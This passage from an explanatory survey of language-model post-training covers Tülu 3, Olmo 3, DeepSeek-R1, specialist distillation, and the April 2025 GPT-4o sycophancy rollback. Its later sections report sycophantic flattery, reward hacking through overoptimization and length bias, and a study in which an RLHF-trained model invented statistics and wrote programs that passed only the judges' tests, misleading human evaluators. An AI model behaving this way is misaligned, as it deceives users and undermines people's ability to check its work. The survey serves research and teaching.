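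This is overoptimization, which means raising a score past the point where real quality stops improving. A learned reward model can overrate a bad reply by mistake, whereas the program here correctly measures what it was written to measure, which is only part of what the user wants. Lambert and colleagues tried adding a reward model's score to the program's, but the results became noisier and they dropped the idea.

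Ettinger and colleagues had more success with a mixture of tasks. When they trained Olmo 3 on checkable instructions alone, its IFEval score rose while its AlpacaEval score fell. When they mixed in math, programming and ordinary chat, and had another language model score the chat replies, both scores stayed high. They also removed the KL penalty and saw no overoptimization as a result.

### Constraints the model has not practiced

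IFEval covers 25 types of constraint, such as a required number of words, and Tülu 3 trained on the same types. To find out whether the skill carried over, Lambert and colleagues wrote a new test with 52 other constraints, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on the new test. Meta's chat model scored similarly, at 80.6 and 26.1.

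The researchers concluded that models generally overfit to IFEval, but the new constraints may also just be harder. One of them requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. An experiment that left the persona data out of supervised fine-tuning gives better evidence of overfitting. Without that data, the IFEval score dropped from 72.8 to 53.6, while the score on new constraints barely changed, going from 17.6 to 18.0.

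*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar constraints, and likewise found that most models overfit to a small set of familiar ones. *VerIF* (2025) had more encouraging results. A model trained with reinforcement learning on five broad kinds of constraint improved on most of IFEval's types, including some it had not practiced. The training used both a program and a language model to check responses. Without the language model, the score on CFBench, another test of constraints, fell from 72.0 to 59.0. Without the program it was 73.0, so the program didn't help there, though both helped on IFEval.

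Olmo 3 gives the strongest evidence that a model's skill at following constraints can carry over to new ones. Its training prompts combined up to five constraints from IFEval and from a training set that accompanies IFBench, and a reply earned a reward only if it met all of them. IFBench's test constraints were new to the model.

| Model | Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
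| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | IFBench | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 |

The Think model, which reasons before it answers, gained 13 points on unfamiliar constraints during reinforcement learning, while the Instruct model gained three. Reasoning may help because the model can check a draft against the constraints before replying. Longer training also helped the 32-billion-parameter Think model, whose IFBench score rose from 47.6 after 750 steps to 68.1 after 2,300.

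The constraints discussed so far are ones a program can verify. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* acknowledges that many of the constraints people actually set can't be verified this way, and that its own can seem contrived. A parent is more likely to ask for a bear story that isn't too scary than for one with 14 e's. Rubric rewards, in which a model scores a reply against written criteria, are one attempt to cover constraints that a program can't check.

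### Three versions of Olmo 3

The institute had first applied Tülu 3's methods to its own base models in OLMo 2, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). For Olmo 3, it post-trained three lines of models. Think writes out its reasoning before answering. Instruct answers directly and briefly, and can call outside tools such as a search engine. RL-Zero is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without demonstrations or preference pairs.

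| Model | Fine-tuning examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B | 939,344 | 271,409 | 29,946 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 2,268,468 | 200,000 | 104,869 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 171,950 |

Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think model. In one test, this raised Instruct's average score from 44.5 to 47.8 without making its answers noticeably longer.

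RL-Zero is mainly for research. Other groups had run this kind of training on base models whose pretraining data was secret, and if that data includes the test questions, even meaningless rewards can seem to work. Olmo 3's pretraining data is public, so researchers can check it for test questions. They can also compare the model before and after each training stage, as *Represented but misread* (2026) did to study how post-training changes the way a model uses what it represents internally.

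### Learning from the gap between two replies

By the end of supervised fine-tuning, Olmo 3 Think had little left to gain from imitation. Ettinger and colleagues had Qwen3 32B, a strong reasoning model from Alibaba, write more replies, and found that training on them made Olmo worse. They then used the same replies in preference pairs, based on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which holds that a model learns from the difference between the two replies in a pair, not from how good either one is. On this view, a model can learn even from a weak reply if the other is weaker in a useful respect.

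Suppose two clumsy bear stories differ mainly in that one includes the seal and the other leaves it out. A model trained to imitate the first learns to include the seal, but it also learns the clumsy prose. DPO instead raises the probability of the first story and lowers that of the second. Because both are clumsy, the effects on prose style largely cancel, and the model mainly learns to include the seal.

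To make such pairs for Olmo 3, the researchers needed no judge. They had Qwen3 32B write the chosen reply to each prompt and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, write the rejected one. These are the averages on ten benchmarks:

| Model | Average |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3 32B, source of the chosen replies | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of the rejected replies | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B in development, after supervised fine-tuning | 70.3 |
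| The same, after more fine-tuning on the chosen replies | 64.5 |
| The same, after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Further training by imitation lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven of the ten, with the largest gains in competition math and programming, but lowered the IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2. Reinforcement learning later made up that loss.

The experiment shows that a model can learn from the contrast between a better and a worse reply when it no longer learns from imitation. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that preference training can also work when the chosen reply is weak, so that a model ends up better than the replies it learned from. The experiment doesn't test this bolder claim, because Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen replies, was much stronger than Olmo.

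The same idea explained a failure in the data for Olmo 3 Instruct. The team had modernized the UltraFeedback procedure with a better judge and better models to write the replies, but training on the new pairs gave an average score of 55.4, against 55.5 for the old ones. Nearly all the replies were now good, so the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. Adding weak models to the pool raised the average to 56.3. Rejecting the worst reply, instead of a random lower-rated one as Zephyr and Tülu 3 had done, raised it to 57.4. Combining these pairs with pairs from the large and small Qwen models raised it to 60.4.

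### Reply length and earlier turns

Large models write longer replies than small ones, and judges tend to prefer long replies, so training on both kinds of pair also made Olmo 3 wordier. In a fifth of the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, the chosen reply was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn prompts, Ettinger and colleagues kept only pairs whose replies differed in length by 100 tokens or less. This lowered math scores after DPO, but the researchers almost always preferred the shorter answers when they read them. The model trained on the filtered pairs also improved more during reinforcement learning, and they suspect this was because it could fit more useful work into the 8,000 tokens allowed for each reply.

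Tülu 3's data averaged 2.4 turns per conversation, and its developers left longer conversations to later work. Olmo 3 Instruct added 10,000 multi-turn prompts to its preference data, just under 4% of the total. For half of them, a model wrote follow-up requests to a single prompt. For the other half, related questions or paraphrases were added before the original prompt, much as in the experiments by Graf and colleagues. The two conversations in each preference pair differed only in the last turn, because conversations that differ in several places are hard to rank. Olmo 3 Instruct's fine-tuning data also included about 85,000 multi-turn conversations involving tool use, in which models played the user, the assistant and the tools.

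In Tülu 3's and Olmo 3's comparisons, as in Anthropic's and Meta's, a clarifying question gets no credit for the replies that follow it. Each project did include about 11,000 fine-tuning prompts from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should not simply carry out, some because they are incomplete. Those prompts make up about 1% of Tülu 3's examples and half a percent of Olmo 3 Instruct's.

### How much people wrote and ranked

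Less than 2% of the replies in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data clearly came from people. Of these, 7,132 are from OpenAssistant and 9,500 are from No Robots, a dataset written by expert annotators. Another 20% of the examples come from FLAN and the multilingual collection Aya, and many of those answers also originated with people. Models wrote most of the rest, including the replies to real users in WildChat. People ranked none of the preference pairs. For the RLVR stage, people contributed the math problems, the known answers and the checking programs.

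Olmo 3 Think used even less human writing. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of its example replies, even for prompts that OpenAssistant's volunteers had already answered. WildChat and OpenAssistant supplied 4% of its fine-tuning prompts. Each preference pair favored the reply from the larger model, and programs or a Qwen model scored replies during reinforcement learning.

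People still compared replies, but at a different point. The researchers gave each promising version of Olmo 3 a "vibe test", in which they read its answers to a set of questions. For Instruct, they took two versions into reinforcement learning, the one with the best benchmark average and one that scored slightly lower but whose answers read better. They then chose the final model by its scores, the length of its replies and another vibe test.

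## What is left of human feedback in DeepSeek-R1 and the open models of 2026

The last stage of Tülu 3's training, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, added little to the smaller models' average scores. Two months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mostly with such rewards. By 2026 several developers of open models were training a separate specialist model for each skill and then combining the specialists into one. Their reports describe few human-written replies and few human comparisons, but human preferences still reach these models in other ways.

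### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek first tried training without demonstrations. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a model straight from pretraining and trained it on math, programming and logic problems. They rewarded replies for correct answers and for marking off the reasoning in the required format. They avoided learned reward models here because they had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. After 10,400 steps, the resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the problems in AIME 2024, a high school math competition, up from 15.6% at the start. They concluded that the base model already had much of the needed ability, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute could bring it out without large-scale human annotation.

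R1-Zero was hard to read, mixed Chinese and English, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a few thousand worked solutions. R1-Zero wrote the originals, and human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results.
2. Apply reinforcement learning to checkable problems, with an extra reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
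3. Sample new solutions, keep the correct ones, and fine-tune the base model on about 600,000 of them. Add about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks.
4. Apply reinforcement learning again, now to both checkable problems and general requests. Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness score the general replies.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
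| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (math) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The second stage raised the math score by 15 points but hardly changed how well the model followed instructions. The chat score rose most in the last stage, when training used the reward models again.

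### Scoring replies against their group

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO's extra network is usually about as large as the policy, and it has trouble predicting the final reward during long reasoning, in which the model may later take back what it wrote earlier. GRPO drops this network and compares several replies to the same prompt. If reply i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

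A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the policy writes four replies to a math problem and only the second is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Reply | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
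| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training makes the second reply more likely and the others less likely. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage. If three of the four replies were correct, each correct one would get an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four were correct or all four were wrong, the model would learn nothing from the problem. The method also works with a reward model's scores. Four bear stories that score 2, 5, 1 and 4 would get advantages of −0.63, 1.26, −1.26 and 0.63.

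GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update and a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. DeepSeek drew 16 replies per question and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move a long way from its starting point. In a test on math problems with a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO when PPO used its usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less memory, computation and tuning.

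### The return of the reward models

The helpfulness reward model in R1's last stage was trained on 66,000 pairs of replies, compared by DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model, rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the order of the replies shuffled. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference, and kept the chosen and rejected replies similar in length overall. For harmlessness, they trained a second model on replies to 106,000 prompts, with each reply labeled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

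Under the instructions given to DeepSeek-V3, asking for clarification counted as more helpful than guessing when a prompt was ambiguous. A clarifying question could therefore win a comparison, though DeepSeek-V3, like human labelers, judged the question without seeing what it led to.

DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead to overoptimization. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. The stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points. Some of that gain may have come from the checkable problems in the same stage, but the second stage, which used only automatic rewards, had added just 5.7 points. A week after R1's release, human votes also placed it joint first on Chatbot Arena in a ranking adjusted for style.

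### Many specialists, one student

Training one model on many kinds of task can improve one skill at the expense of another. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls this a "see-saw" effect and proposes multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Developers first train a specialist, or teacher, for each area, such as math, programming or safety. The final model, called the student, then writes its own replies, and the relevant teacher provides a score for every token. If S is the student and T the teacher, the advantage of token y_t is

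A_t = log π_T(y_t | x, earlier tokens) − log π_S(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

Suppose the student is writing the bear story and picks a word it gave a probability of 0.2. If the teacher gives that word 0.4, the advantage is +0.69 and training makes the word more likely. If the student gave the next word 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the advantage is −2.3. When the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero. Each token gets its own advantage, whereas GRPO assigns one to the whole reply. Because the student writes the text, it is also corrected in the situations its own mistakes lead to, which doesn't happen in ordinary imitation.

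Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, add that the method has spread partly because separate teams can train specialists in parallel. DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten specialists. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve.

MiMo-V2-Flash matched or beat its best teacher on 8 of 12 benchmarks after distillation, but its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2. No specialist had scored higher than the student on that test. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, distillation closed 88% of the gap between student and teacher on a software engineering test but only 17% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) suggests that the student rarely produced the lines of reasoning those questions needed, so the teacher had little to correct.

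Distillation also works badly when the teacher and student are too different. NVIDIA found that fine-tuning the student a little on a teacher's data before distillation raised its final score on office tasks from 35.3 to 46.7. In *MOPD* (2026), replacing a math teacher with a stronger model of different origin made training unstable, and one version collapsed after about 18 steps.

Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports comparing probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, because scores based only on the chosen token are noisy. NVIDIA found that this method gave no improvement and did worse on some agent tasks.

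### Training in stages or all together

GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general chat. Later stages can damage skills learned earlier, so training ends with a round of distillation in which the model's own earlier versions are the teachers (*GLM-5*, 2026). The token-level calculation is the same as in MOPD, but the teachers come from successive stages rather than from parallel training.

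Lambert and Timbers describe a simpler sequence for Kimi K2.5. Moonshot AI fine-tuned the model on text alone, then trained it on coding, vision, reasoning and agent tasks through joint reinforcement learning on text and images. Lambert and Timbers found no mention of MOPD. Lambert cautions on Interconnects that such recipes may be more alike in practice than they appear in the reports.

### Who supplies the training data for chat

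The technical reports give much more detail about math and programming than about ordinary conversation. For general chat, they identify these sources:

| Model | Replies for supervised fine-tuning | Preferences | Rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reused DeepSeek-V3 data and human annotation; shares not disclosed | DeepSeek-V3 for helpfulness; safety labelers not identified | Two learned reward models |
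| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi's own specialist models | No comparisons described | A judge model with rubrics and reference answers; their authors not disclosed |
| GLM-5 | Not disclosed, though people helped filter role-play data | Not disclosed | Rules, reward models and judge models, with expert human replies as a guide to style |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Not disclosed | A "minimal set" of human annotations; size and content not disclosed | The model itself, guided by rubrics; their authors not disclosed |
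| Nemotron 3 Ultra | GLM-5, with a reward model choosing the best reply | Source not given in the account of the reward model | A version of Nemotron 3 Ultra trained to compare replies |

The missing entries make it impossible to calculate what share of the data came from people. They also make the table a weaker test of Lambert's judgment on Interconnects that almost every part of InstructGPT's recipe has gone. He says developers now use few human demonstrations and no longer use reward models as the main target of reinforcement learning. He thinks some human preference data remains but guesses that synthetic data plays a much larger part. He is describing only what developers have made public.

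The evidence on demonstrations mostly supports him. Models wrote the chat replies for MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra. GLM-5 is a partial exception. Its developers found that training only on model-written replies tends to produce verbose, formulaic text, so they brought in replies by human experts. They don't say how many they used or exactly how these affect the reward.

None of the five reports in the table describes a DPO stage, which fits Timbers's view that the leading recipes have dropped it. Preferences remain in use, since developers can train a reward model on them instead.

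The claim about reward models holds for training as a whole but not for chat. R1's biggest improvement in chat came in the stage that used reward models. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat specialist through several rounds of RLHF, and Timbers notes that an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Super, gained a lot from its RLHF stage. NVIDIA also found that more capable policies were more likely to exploit a weaker reward model, so it built a stronger one from Ultra. This reward model, like DeepSeek-V4's, is a language model that can reason about a reply before scoring it. In DeepSeek-V4, the same network writes and judges replies, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both.

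### Human preferences at second hand

Human preferences can also reach a model through other models, as they did with Zephyr, which learned from GPT-4's ratings. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it may have absorbed knowledge from them. It could also have picked up some human preferences from those answers before it judged any pairs for R1. Nemotron 3 Ultra learned to chat partly from GLM-5's replies, so the experts who wrote for Z.ai may have influenced NVIDIA's model too. None of the reports measures how strong these effects are.

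People also supply many of the requests. NVIDIA started its chat data from prompts in public collections of real conversations, such as WildChat, then had GLM-5 play both the user and the assistant. The simulated user might ask for clarification, challenge an assumption or change the task. NVIDIA sometimes put a weaker reply in an earlier turn and trained the model only on the last reply, so that it would learn to answer well after a poor start.

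R1 had almost no practice with multi-turn conversation. Its 800,000 fine-tuning examples averaged 1.0 rounds each, and Guo and colleagues warned that this might limit it in longer exchanges. NVIDIA trained a specialist model on instructions that change partway through a conversation, a case that Llama 2-Chat's developers had left for later. On MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 60.3 before distillation and 63.8 after it.

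## How approval ratings went wrong in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most of the preference data described so far came from paid labelers, volunteers or other models. In April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model partly on ratings from users. This version flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

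### The update and its withdrawal

ChatGPT users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, which reflect qualities such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs ratings. It also changed the use of fresher data and of memory, which carries information about a user from one chat to the next. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

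The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and decided to release the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

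The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, have volunteers try some models before release, and announce even small updates. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), the company had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several default personalities.

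### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI knew what it had changed, what its tests had shown and why it had released the model, but it was less sure what had caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have caused it in combination. It believed that they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger. It had seen ChatGPT's memory feature make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. OpenAI did not report training the same model without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much they contributed.

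The suspected mechanism is simple, though. Suppose a user has written a dull story about a bear and a seal and asks whether to send it to a publisher. One reply points out that nothing happens in the middle, and another calls the story a masterpiece. OpenAI has not published its weights or scores, so these numbers are invented:

| Reply | Main reward | Thumbs reward | Total at 80% main, 20% thumbs | Total at 60% main, 40% thumbs |
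| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candid | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Flattering | 2 | 3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The main reward favors the candid reply throughout. Once its weight falls below two thirds, training makes the flattering reply more likely anyway.

Users also rate a reply before they know how its advice will turn out. The writer may give the flattering reply a thumbs-up today and get a rejection letter in three months, but the rating won't change. This is probably what OpenAI meant when it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

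People can prefer a model that makes them behave worse. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 people that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize or make up with the other person in a conflict. They also trusted the model more and were more interested in using it again. Such a model would do well in an A/B test that measures how much users like it.

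### Do raters prefer agreement?

Researchers had found signs of the problem about a year and a half before the incident. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

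To see whether human preferences could explain this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or assertive. They fitted a model to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favored truthful replies, other things being equal.

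Sharma and colleagues next tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. In each prompt, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and the researchers compared the model's scores for replies that agreed with the user and replies that corrected them. The agreeing reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply won 45% of the time. The researchers made this a stress test by using the most convincing of 4,096 attempts as each agreeing reply. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also favored the explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

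During reinforcement learning with this reward model, Claude 2 became more likely to give biased feedback and to repeat users' mistakes. But repeated mistakes became less common when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons cannot be its only source.

A larger study by researchers at Meta suggests that raters' liking for agreement is weaker than this work might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is appropriate when the user is right. They had a language model judge both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The "gap" below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the share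 in which it was the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena most resembles ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, because its votes come from ordinary users who submit their own prompts. It also shows by far the largest preference for agreement when someone is wrong about a moral question. The datasets also differ in their prompts and the models that wrote the replies, among other things, so the table can't show that the preference is larger because users rated replies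 to their own prompts.

### When training strengthens agreement

Training could in principle remove a small bias among raters or amplify it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out which will happen. They start from the solution that underlies DPO, in which the best policy weights each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

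Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and suppose that every reply either agrees with the belief or does not. If the starting model agrees with probability p, then after training it agrees with probability

p′ = p · m₁ / ( p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀ )

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its other replies. Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

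If p is 30%, β is 0.1, and every agreeing reply gets 0.07 more reward than every correction, then m₁ is about twice m₀ and agreement rises to 46%. If the starting model agrees only 1% of the time, the same reward difference raises agreement to 2%. A model that gives the facts high probability produces few agreeing replies for training to reinforce.

When the reward has little weight relative to the KL penalty, only the average rewards matter, and agreement increases if agreeing replies score higher on average. When the reward has more weight, a few replies with very high scores can dominate m₁ or m₀ and reverse the direction of this change.

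The reward is learned from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the learned reward is higher for agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing reply is positive. Agreement can win most comparisons and still receive a lower average reward, because a few corrections that nearly everyone prefers can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose the agreeing reply has a 60% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten and a 1% chance in the tenth. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so the average reward is slightly higher for correction.

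Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Someone who believes a falsehood will tend to see a reply that repeats it as correct. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, whereas InstructGPT's labelers usually rated replies to other people's prompts.

The proofs assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can fit them freely and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. The researchers tested whether the condition for amplification arises in practice, using questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then used a reward model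 to choose the best of several replies from a separate language model. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. However, the agreeing and correcting replies were generated with different instructions, so some of the difference in reward could reflect style, such as a more encouraging tone.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward of any reply that endorses one:

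λ = β · log( m₁ / m₀ ), or zero if that is negative

In the example above, λ is 0.07, which cancels the advantage of the agreeing replies and leaves the model agreeing 30% of the time, as before. The penalty does not remove sycophancy that the starting model already had. It also requires a program that can recognize a false belief and a reply that endorses it, and the model could learn to exploit that program's mistakes. The researchers have not trained a model with this correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when it was used to choose among sampled replies.

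### Too much optimization

A reward that favors flattery can do harm from the first training step. Overoptimization is a different failure, in which training first improves the model and then makes it worse while the reward model's score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Checking real quality at every stage would have required a huge number of human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead of people. They trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on comparisons it had judged. They then trained policies on these models' scores and used the InstructGPT model to measure true quality.

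Let d be the square root of the KL distance between the trained policy and its starting point. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that true quality follows

R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

where the starting model's quality counts as zero. The number a determines how fast quality rises at first, and b how soon the reward model's errors take over. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the curve looks like this:

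| d | KL distance | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The curve peaks where its slope, a − b − b ln d, is zero, which happens when ln d = 1.5, or d is about 4.5. Quality returns to its starting level when ln d = 2.5, or d is about 12.2, and beyond that point the model is worse than it was before training. The score being optimized keeps rising, so developers can't detect the decline from that score.

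Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than guessing. The KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, without raising its peak, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found an exact law for the effect of the amount of data.

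The problem persists without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality.

OpenAI has not published evidence that GPT-4o had passed such a peak. It said that a new signal had weakened an old one, which suggests that the problem came from a change in what the reward favored rather than from too much training on an unchanged reward.

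### Length

Overoptimization often makes replies longer. People tend to prefer replies that contain more, and these are usually longer, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself, which is called length bias. A policy can then raise its score by adding three paragraphs about the sand to a story about a bear on a beach. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 case in which a model trained on Stack Exchange upvotes wrote long replies of lower quality.

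Correcting for length is not enough to prevent overoptimization. In the experiments with DPO-type methods, a length correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but it did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models that could not move far from their starting point, relied more on length, and may have lacked the capacity to learn subtler signs of quality.

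### More convincing, but not more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can produce faults that people miss, as well as obvious ones such as excessive length. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another of about the same size to solve programming problems. Human judges had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program and earned more for correct judgments.

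For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of such arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded a reply if its program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the judges, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. After reinforcement learning with PPO, people approved of more replies in all three setups, but the share of correct replies barely changed.

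| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong replies accepted before | Wrong replies accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model had learned to defend wrong answers better. Before training, it sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other. Afterward, its arguments were consistent and it invented more believable evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics to support a wrong answer about academic journals, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree. Its programs also became harder to read, so the judges relied more on running tests. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the full set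 but typically failed the judge's first test.

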